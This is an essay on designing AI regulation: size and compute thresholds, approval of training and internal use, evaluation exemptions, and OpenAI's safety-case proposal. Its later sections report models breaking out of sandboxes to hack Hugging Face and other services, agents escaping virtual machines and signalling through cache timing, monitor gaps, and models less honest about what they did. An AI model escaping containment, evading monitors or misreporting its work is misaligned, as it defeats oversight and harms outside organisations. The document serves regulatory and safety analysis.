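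SB 53 applies some duties to every developer above its compute threshold and stricter ones only to those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as Kodama and Chen explain. New York and Illinois use the same revenue figure. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a laboratory that launches a product in January and earns $600 million by December has no extra duties until the following January.

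Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan changed their approach within two months. Under their June draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a company with $50 million or less in revenue is not a frontier developer at all, whatever it trains. In July Obernolte introduced the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which drops that condition. It creates three tiers:

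- Every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases a new model and report serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours.
- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, developers must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

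A developer that reaches the middle tier has at least 90 days to comply. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin of Florida says that tying coverage to research investment spares start-ups. The $1 billion figure also spares some companies that are not small. A developer could do nine training runs of 10^26 FLOP in three years, at about $100 million each, and stay in the lowest tier if it spent less than $100 million on everything else.

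The FRONTIER Act would let the new official in charge raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let a company use only 10^25 FLOP to build a model as dangerous as those the law covers, only Congress could extend the law to it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so its size test would largely replace the state ones.

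Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich parent company from getting the exemption by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But both House texts define an affiliate as a firm connected to another by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition excludes a parent that owns the developer directly. A court would probably read it more broadly, but California's law avoids the question by covering both direct and indirect control. Investors with minority stakes don't normally control a company, so none of these laws would add their revenue.

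The European Union's AI Act instead gives small firms simpler documentation and lower maximum fines for many violations, and calls for simpler ways for them to meet the duties on general-purpose models. Small firms must still meet the safety duties for models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. This lowers their compliance costs without exempting dangerous models, though some fixed cost remains.

### A laboratory with $3 billion and no revenue

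All the revenue tests are based on the assumption that a company with few sales can't do much harm. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a good test of that assumption. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion. It had no product and no revenue, and it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

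SSI has not disclosed how much compute it uses. Suppose it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for about $200 million, and uses it only internally. SB 1047 would have covered the model, because its coverage did not depend on revenue. ARI's proposal would also cover it. Under SB 53, SSI would have the basic duties but not the stricter ones. Under the Great American draft, it would have no duties as a frontier developer.

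Under the FRONTIER Act, SSI would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent all $3 billion, because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to move up. If either alone were enough, as in one reading of Anthropic's proposal, SSI would move up once it had spent $1 billion.

The outcome might depend on what counts as revenue, which neither House text defines. At 4% interest, $2 billion in the bank earns $80 million a year. If gross revenue includes interest, SSI would exceed both bills' $50 million thresholds even with no customers. Accountants usually list interest separately from sales, so SSI would have a good argument that interest doesn't count.

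In Europe, SSI could qualify as a small or medium-sized enterprise if it had fewer than 250 staff and no large company controlled it. A firm with no turnover meets the financial condition no matter how much cash it holds.

Revenue is a more reasonable measure for a law about products. A company with large sales usually has many users, so a faulty model can harm more people, and the company can afford the paperwork. These reasons have little to do with whether a model might escape during testing or be stolen before release. An approval regime meant to prevent those harms would fail if it exempted low-revenue laboratories, because such a laboratory could train a frontier model without approval.

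The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by separating paperwork from the power to stop a project. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's training or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

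However, the secretary might not know when to use this power on a company like SSI, because only developers in the higher tiers have to register or send regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A laboratory in the lowest tier that never released a model would not have to tell the government anything until a serious incident happened.

### A strong model from a cheap training run

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is a problem for a different reason. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and claimed results close to those of leading American models. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives:

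**6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, based on an assumed rental price for its chips. The company has since released stronger models, but V3's published figures show how far below the thresholds a low-cost developer can be. A successor could use 30 times as much compute before reaching 10^26 FLOP, or cost nearly 18 times as much before reaching SB 1047's $100 million threshold.

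The cost figure also depends on what is counted. DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that rules that ignore repeated computation and abandoned branches would let developers hide a substantial part of their work from oversight. But it would exclude freely available resources, so a small firm that fine-tuned V3 would not have to add DeepSeek's costs to its own.

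A model's low price does not determine whether it is dangerous or safe. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested R1-0528, a reasoning model built on V3. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. This is evidence of weak safeguards rather than unusual capabilities, but weak safeguards matter more once a cheap model can do something dangerous.

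The table applies each test to SSI's hypothetical run and to V3. It leaves out the question of interest income and treats each developer as within the law's territory, though in practice an American agency could do little to stop a training run in China.

| Test | SSI after a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP | DeepSeek after training V3 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Full duties | None |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Basic duties | None |
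| Illinois SB 315 | Below the $500 million tier | Below it, unless affiliates' revenue counts |
| Great American AI Act draft | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Basic duties and emergency orders | None |
| ARI | Full duties | None |
| EU | Safety duties if it releases the model there, with relief for small firms | Documentation duties for general-purpose models |

DeepSeek could count as a large company because of its affiliates. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer. If the fund manages $8 billion, charges 1% a year and keeps a fifth of a 30% gain, it earns $560 million, which is above the $500 million limit. That revenue wouldn't matter under the laws and bills that first require 10^26 FLOP, because V3 used far less compute.

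Lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover V3, but it would also cover models that few people consider dangerous. The European Commission can instead designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. That could work for a cheap model after training, when officials can test it. Under an approval regime, however, officials have to decide before training, and a developer's low budget is a poor reason to assume that the model will be weak.

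### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators should stop basing coverage on the model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) had already argued against making the model the unit of regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the year's delay in a test based only on past spending.

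Ball and Ramakrishnan consider regulating AI developers more like regulating banks than approving drugs. A regulator can approve a drug before sale because the drug stays much the same afterwards, but a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank itself fails. Similarly, an AI company may lose an important algorithm to a foreign spy, hire someone who sabotages its systems, or run hundreds of small models together, and a rule about individual large models would miss all three. They also warn against a trigger based on dangerous capabilities, because it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

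A spending test is also easier to apply because officials don't have to decide whether failed runs count as training compute or when a modified model becomes a new one. Frontier companies change more slowly than their methods, so legislators will probably need to update the test less often.

This would amount to a complete exemption for start-ups and for safety researchers outside the large companies. A university group spends nowhere near $1 billion, so nobody would have to count the compute in its base model or judge its purpose.

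This approach is weak for an approval regime because it identifies companies, while a permit has to apply to a particular run or project. If every run at a covered company needed permission, Anthropic would have to apply before each small experiment on a model organism. If only dangerous runs needed permission, the law would again need a compute threshold or some other test for the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for combining the two approaches, as in a law covering anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and also spends a certain amount each year. But that law would again leave out a laboratory that spends little and has one very large model.

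Ball and Ramakrishnan also admit that their approach could cover too little. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, many of their developers would fall below any reasonable spending limit, and the pair say they have no very good answer for that. SSI might already fall below the limit they propose, since a company with $3 billion in total could spend less than $1 billion every year. Such gaps matter less for the purpose they emphasise, which is to help the public and the government learn about the risks. Officials will learn a great deal from a disclosure law that covers the five to ten leading companies, even if it misses a few others, whereas an approval regime may fail if it misses one.

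Companies could also split their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious. Computing power that an investor provides in exchange for shares may be harder to count, because the FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred" and a developer might argue that it paid nothing.

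A company test can also cover too much. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise against using compute alone, but they also warn that a test based on general company size may include large firms that are only exploring AI. Spending on AI is therefore a better measure than total revenue or staff. The state laws avoid the problem by applying the company test only to developers of frontier models.

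*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends cost and compute thresholds as perhaps the only workable measures until governments can evaluate AI systems well. Its case is strongest for rules such as registration, which burden a developer little if the threshold is wrong. It calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before a government uses such a threshold to restrict what developers may do, and a rule that can forbid training is such a restriction.

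### What firms do just below a size limit

Any size limit gives firms a reason to stay below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. For example, the firm must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and it faces stricter rules on collective dismissals. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these laws cost.

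Garicano and colleagues found an unusually large number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, a pattern economists call bunching. From its size, they estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. Productive firms stayed too small, and workers who would have had jobs there worked elsewhere or not at all. The total loss came to 3.4% of national income, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, while small firms gained because they could hire more cheaply.

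Those percentages depend on French labour law and wages, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of an AI law. The same behaviour should occur under an AI law, but its strength will depend on what the law measures.

Fast-growing AI companies would probably make little effort to keep their revenue just below an exemption limit. Suppose crossing $500 million adds $5 million a year in compliance costs, and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. It would need $25 million in extra revenue to cover those costs. A company whose revenue triples every year would add that much to its annual revenue in about 16 days. It might delay a few invoices from December to January, but it would be unlikely to turn away customers for long. A slow-growing company would have more reason to stay below the limit.

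Bunching below a compute threshold could be much stronger than in France. A firm that refuses to hire a fiftieth employee loses that person's work, but a developer can choose the size of a training run in advance and give up very little. By the scaling law behind Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP raises the model's error by only:

**0.9^(−0.15) − 1 ≈ 1.6%**

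A developer that could avoid months of waiting by training a slightly less capable model would usually do so. Unlike the French firms, it would cause little economic loss, but it would reduce safety, because a model almost as capable as those the law covers would escape review.

When duties rise in steps, as in the FRONTIER Act, crossing each limit adds less of a burden, so developers have less reason to stay below it. Permits are harder to phase in, since a run either needs one or doesn't. But a law that required a permit above 10^26 FLOP could also require a one-page notice from 10^25 FLOP upwards. A run of that size costs about $10 million, so few start-ups would ever have to file a notice. Officials would still learn about SSI's next large model and any sudden cluster of runs just below the permit threshold, at 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP.

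## Safety work inside frontier developers

Exemptions for universities and small firms do not cover the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An approval regime would affect these teams mainly through its rule on internal use, because much of their work is running unreleased models to see what they do.

### Approval needs tests, and tests need approval

Suppose a company finishes training a model and asks for permission to use it internally. The authority wants to know whether the model can break into computer systems and whether it deceives people, and the company has to run the model to find out. If the law forbids internal use without approval and counts these tests as internal use, the company can't produce the evidence the authority needs to decide. Interpretability research has the same problem, because researchers have to run a model to record its activations.

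A separate permit for training doesn't solve the problem, because the model runs during reinforcement learning, often with tools, long before the company could apply to use the finished version.

The authority could instead approve a model in stages. A first permit would let the company test the model in a closed environment, and the company would then use the results to apply for permission to use it more widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a private version of this process. In the research stage, the company trains and tests models in sandboxes, which are isolated software environments. In internal deployment, employees use a model for practical work, and in external deployment, people outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage, but its own staff carry out the reviews and a committee of its board oversees them.

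Some evidence about a model's safety appears only when people use it after testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees limited use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A regulator who demanded complete test results before any employee used the model would not have known to ask for the new tests. A staged regime therefore needs a small, supervised trial between laboratory testing and general internal use.

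### Definitions that exempt all internal work

Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) avoids the circular problem by not restricting internal use. It bars developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in a federal testing programme, and it defines "deploy" as providing access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could test a model, examine its internals and retrain it without deploying it. Using the model for years to write the company's own software would not count as deployment either.

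Some of the bill's duties begin before a system is released. Covered developers include anyone who takes steps to start training an advanced system meant for use in commerce. They would have to join the Department of Energy's programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Refusing would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day, even for a developer that never released anything. The government could therefore learn about an internal model, but it could not make the company wait for approval.

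A definition based on custody could also disadvantage outside testers. A company that sends a model to an independent evaluator arguably gives access outside its custody, while its own staff can run the same test freely. This matters little under S. 2938, because a company that takes part in the programme may deploy. But if an approval regime borrowed the definition, companies could test an unapproved model themselves but might need permission to let outsiders check their results.

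Existing company policies also concentrate on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European rules, applies to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter about the most dangerous models. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

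A law could instead define deployment by what the model is used for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts a system as deployed when its developer releases it to certain users or applies it to certain real-world tasks, and treats training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. Under this definition, using a model to write a company's product code is deployment even if the weights never leave the company, but studying it in an interpretability experiment is not. Legislators could get a similar result by requiring approval for all internal use except listed activities, such as evaluation, interpretability and safety training.

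| Activity with an unapproved frontier model | Approval needed only for access outside the developer's custody | Approval needed for all internal use | Approval needed for internal use except listed safety activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations while the model reads fixed text | Free | Needs approval | Free |
| Testing its hacking skills in a sandbox | Free | Needs approval | Free |
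| Training it to stop deceiving users | Free | Needs approval if the model runs during training | Free |
| Letting employees write product code with it | Free | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Letting it work as an alignment researcher | Free | Needs approval | Unclear |
| Sending it to an outside tester | Probably needs approval | Depends on whether the tester's use counts as internal | Free if the list includes outside tests |

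Of these designs, the list is the best for safety teams that also want some control over internal use, but companies could abuse some items more easily than others. Recording activations does nothing for a company's customers, so the company would gain little by mislabelling it. Safety training is much easier to abuse. Only 5% of the data in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment rewarded beneficial traits. A company could use the same mix in a commercial run of 10^25 FLOP and call the whole run safety training, although about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would go on ordinary product data. The exemption would need a cap on new compute to prevent this.

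### Whether evaluation deserves an automatic exemption

Evaluation looks like the safest item on the list because its purpose is to find dangers before they cause harm. For example, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests showed that it was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done and at staying within its instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A law that forbade running the model before approval would have prevented those tests.

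The worst known breaches of 2026 happened during evaluations. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). MeriTalk (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from third-party evaluation environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It also describes a Meta model that hacked another company after a test setup error gave it internet access.

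These cases all stem from how testers measure a model's hacking ability. They give the model tools and a hard target, and they may switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models in the Hugging Face breach were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had expected the sandbox to contain them. A model can be more dangerous in such a test than when it is helping an employee with a spreadsheet.

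Companies also have reasons to rush. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint from The New York Times, reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to release the models on time. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI takes security reports seriously but needs to "move faster". The company later said that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not covered every other run that used tools. An automatic exemption for evaluation would have created much the same gap in the law.

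### What the companies stopped, and what continued

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued so that it could study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

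The stoppage also applied to safety research, because the first halt depended on what a model could reach, regardless of the experiment's purpose. Much of the work on Astra, then OpenAI's most capable unreleased model, was still on hold in August, pending more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those environments first. This is a useful precedent for a regulator because the company gave safety work priority but still held it to the security conditions.

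The second pause came after an agent that should have had no internet access reached an outside chatbot during training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

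OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended that pause and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have begun around 20 September, several days before the public heard of it.

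During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found flaws that the company had to fix before it could restart training. OpenAI had to use models to end its pause on using them, so a legal moratorium on internal use could last longer than anyone intended if it had no exception for this kind of security test.

Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations, and it later resumed them. Its October draft bill would leave companies free to run internal tests until a court suspended a model. OpenAI has since put more emphasis on outside checks, signing agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors, who will examine its models during training and internal use.

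### An exemption that depends on what the model can reach

The breaches are a strong reason not to exempt everything called evaluation, but a much weaker one when a test only lets the model answer questions. A model that takes a multiple-choice test or processes fixed text while researchers record its activations can't break into anything. It could still mislead the person reading its answers, but so could any model researchers study. A law could exempt such tests automatically, with no limit on how many a company runs.

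Tests that give a model tools need conditions, such as keeping the model off the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". The company built an offline collection of web pages for its agents to practise on. Any evaluation that does need live access could require individual approval.

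Disconnecting a model is difficult. OpenAI had kept a few connections for tasks such as logging and authentication, and its test agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, Business Standard reports. Some agents escaped from virtual machines, simulated computers meant to confine them. Others passed messages by changing how quickly data loaded from a processor's cache. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune. However, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI safeguards, had reported a flaw that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, The Straits Times reports.

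An exempt test with tools should therefore have live monitoring. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. At that rate, a test that used $50,000 of compute would cost another $10,000 to monitor, which a frontier developer can easily afford. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour may be too long if an agent is already outside the sandbox, so monitoring can't replace isolation.

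These conditions would prevent some useful experiments, such as testing how a model behaves on the real internet with its safeguards switched off. That is a reasonable loss for an automatic exemption, since the authority could still approve such tests individually. The conditions make less sense for an old open-weight model that anyone can already run online, so a law should apply them only to models more capable than those already public.

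### When an AI agent does the alignment research

An exemption list that includes alignment research creates another loophole if AI agents do the research, because an agent working to make models more capable does the same things with the same tools.

Chen and colleagues' experiments counted as alignment research mainly because the agents chose training methods by their scores on alignment tests. If the tests had covered mathematics instead, the same agents would have searched for better ways to teach models mathematics. Someone could swap the tests in a few minutes. An agent could also discover a more efficient training method while working on a genuine alignment task, and the company would have no reason to ignore it.

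Training an agent to be a better alignment researcher raises a similar problem, because most of what it learns would be general skill in machine learning. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports OpenAI's view that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that developers should not pursue it until they can do so safely. The company also warned that people could lose practical control of development if AI systems did more of the work. An exemption for automated alignment research could bring that about, because a company could keep an unapproved model working around the clock as long as it gave the model alignment problems.

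Legislators could close much of this loophole by exempting experiments on an unapproved model but requiring approval for internal use of any model that writes the code and directs the runs. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.8 would have needed approval once in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, and its 1,601 attempts on small models would have needed none.

The main objection is that a developer's newest model may also be its best alignment researcher. If safety depends on keeping up with fast progress in capabilities, waiting several months to use that model could set safety work back. But nobody has yet established that the model is itself aligned, and Bowkis and colleagues' warning about errors that neither people nor other agents notice applies most strongly to it. A compromise would let an unapproved model suggest ideas and criticise results in writing, while people or an approved model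 ran the experiments. The developer would get some of the benefit, and the unapproved model could not start a training run.

This would not stop an approved agent from switching to capabilities research. An approval regime may not need to stop that if it controls the resulting training runs, but its exemption for alignment experiments would have to exclude those runs.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

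On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed a different kind of control. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

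The argument has three technical parts. The developer has to show that training discourages misbehaviour, that the sandbox will contain the model, and that monitors will detect problems. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review that follows. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. A head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.

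This would help a regulator with the circular problem, because it could judge the sandbox and the monitoring before the model existed and leave questions about the model's behaviour until the model could be tested. The dissenting report would also show officials where the company's staff disagreed.

The proposal has a large gap, however. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They would have applied to the September incident, which happened in training, but might not have required a safety case for the July evaluation that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. A law based on the proposal should also cover tests that give a frontier model tools.

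OpenAI's employees would also write the case, criticise it and hold all the vetoes. Dissent is useful only if staff feel free to offer it, and the company dismissed three safety researchers soon after it published the proposal. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Because outsiders can't tell who is right, an authority has a reason to want a reviewer whom the company can't dismiss.

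The four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, could partly fill that role. OpenAI describes their work as complementing its safety cases. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Under the agreements as described, the assessors also cannot veto a run.

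OpenAI has since asked for similar checks across the industry, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. It wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time AI reaches an agreed level of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The company has not said where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

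### Whether safety runs should need a safety case

A safety experiment that trains a frontier model with tools can be as dangerous as a commercial run, so it should need a safety case too. Similarly, OpenAI's guidelines encourage developers to attack their own sandboxes with partly trained frontier models, but "subject to a safety analysis", as quoted in The Indian Express.

A researcher who builds a model organism can't argue that training will discourage misbehaviour, since the aim is to produce it. The case for the experiment would have to rest instead on the sandbox, the monitoring, or evidence that the model is too weak to do harm. If the model has 1 billion parameters and no tools, a paragraph would be enough to show this weakness. A developer training a frontier model to deceive its supervisors would need stronger containment than for an ordinary product run.

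Some of OpenAI's guidelines would also need exceptions. They tell developers to avoid rewarding a model for cheating, but Golechha and colleagues did so deliberately to study the consequences. The guidelines also say that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to hide its intentions if they do. Researchers would have to show a grader the reasoning to measure that effect. A regulator that turned the guidelines into requirements without exceptions would ban experiments on the failures they are meant to prevent.

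The paperwork need not be heavy if experiments share an environment. Suppose a full safety case takes 200 hours of staff time, of which 150 go on the sandbox and monitoring and 50 on the particular run. For a programme of 40 experiments, the total is:

**hours = shared work + number of runs × work on each run**

Writing 40 separate cases would take 8,000 hours. Sharing the work on the sandbox and monitoring would cut that to 150 + 40 × 50 = 2,150 hours. Writing one case for all runs within stated limits on the base model, the tools and the amount of training, then doing a one-hour check for each run, would take 240 hours in total. A team would have to write a new case before giving the model a new tool or moving to a stronger base model.

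## Fast-track approval and checks on false claims

A safety case that covers forty experiments keeps the permit requirement but reduces the work needed to meet it. Several other methods do the same, from a signed declaration to work under an operator's supervision. They differ in what the researcher files, who reads it, how long the researcher waits and how easily a dishonest developer could abuse them.

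To compare them, suppose a university team wants to make twelve model organisms from the 400-billion-parameter open-weight model in the first section's example. Each run takes 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP and costs about $240. As in the earlier example of delay, the team does the three-week runs one at a time, so the project takes 36 weeks without review. Suppose also that the law counts the base model's compute, so all twelve runs need approval.

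### Self-certification, and why California dropped it

Self-certification involves no waiting, because nobody examines the developer's declaration unless an official later has reason to doubt it.

California considered a version of this in SB 1047. Under an April 2024 draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer would decide before training a covered model whether the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption." An earlier draft had called this a "positive safety determination."

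To pass the test, a developer needed reasonable assurance that its model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 2024 hearing. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and for later modifications, including fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. A model that passed was exempt from the bill's later duties.

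The exemption depended on what the model could do, regardless of the developer's purpose. A company training an ordinary commercial model could have used it, but a safety team that wanted to build a model with dangerous skills in order to study it could not.

The committee dropped the exemption for two reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, complained that the exemption put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they had to rule out danger before training a model but had to train it to find out whether it was dangerous. The committee also saw little sense in treating models above a compute threshold as inherently risky and then exempting some of them. Under its amendments, before training a covered model, every developer would have to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. They would then have to assess the risks before using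 it.

The Chamber's objection is strong for a model more capable than any before it, but weaker for one that resembles existing models. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi argues that the exemption handled false alarms very well, because a developer whose model was less capable than others already known to be harmless only had to point that out. *Thoughts on SB 1047* also says that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety. Both have a point, since compute is only a rough guide to danger. But SB 1047 never required permission to train. In an approval regime, the same exemption would let a company train a very large model based on its own forecast.

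SB 1047 later protected small fine-tuning projects more simply. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model would have no duties, and no agency could change that figure. The university's twelve runs cost $2,880 in total, far below the limit. Developers can check whether they will stay under a spending limit before they start training, which avoids the catch-22.

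Self-certification works best when someone can verify the promise later. A provision in federal regulations (eCFR) on AI chip exports has each recipient sign a one-time certificate agreeing not to pass the chips on. (The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created this provision.) An inspector can visit the recipient and count the chips, but a promise to train a model only for research is much harder to check.

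### Notice before starting

A notice requirement adds one step, which is telling the authority about the run before it begins. The researcher doesn't wait for an answer.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation that campaigned for AI permits, published a model bill in April 2024 that would require them. The bill divides AI systems into tiers, with the "medium-concern" tier initially starting at 10^24 FLOP in the final training run. Developers of medium-concern systems would register a plan giving the purpose, the location, the maximum compute and the system's scores on official benchmarks. They would then test the system every month, and stop training and report to the agency if it reached 80% on any of the specified benchmarks. In *RTFB*, a section-by-section review of the bill, thezvi finds it odd to ask for benchmark scores before training has started.

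The main benefit of notice is that inspectors can arrive while the run is still going. If an authority hears about a run like the hypothetical 10^25 FLOP one described earlier on the day it starts, it has about four weeks to investigate. Under self-certification, it might learn of the run from a paper published a year later.

A notice requirement stays light only if the authority can't easily use it to block work. The June 2026 executive order on sharing models before release sets a voluntary 30-day window and disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Critics including the Center for American Progress, a think tank, consider the order licensing in practice, because the administration used export controls the same month to force two Anthropic models out of public access. A training law could keep its notice requirement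 from turning into licensing by forbidding officials to delay a run unless they have specific evidence of danger.

### Approval by default

To start a new drug trial in the United States, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with its plan for the trial and the results of earlier laboratory and animal tests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency allows it, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. Once the application is in effect, it exempts the drug from the approval it would need before sale, as the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* explains, so the company can ship the drug to the doctors running the trial.

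FDA staff who studied applications from 2013 found that the agency had put about 9% of them on hold. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999) requires the agency to respond within 30 days of receiving a company's complete answer to its objections. If the company takes two weeks to write one and the FDA accepts it, the total wait is 74 days.

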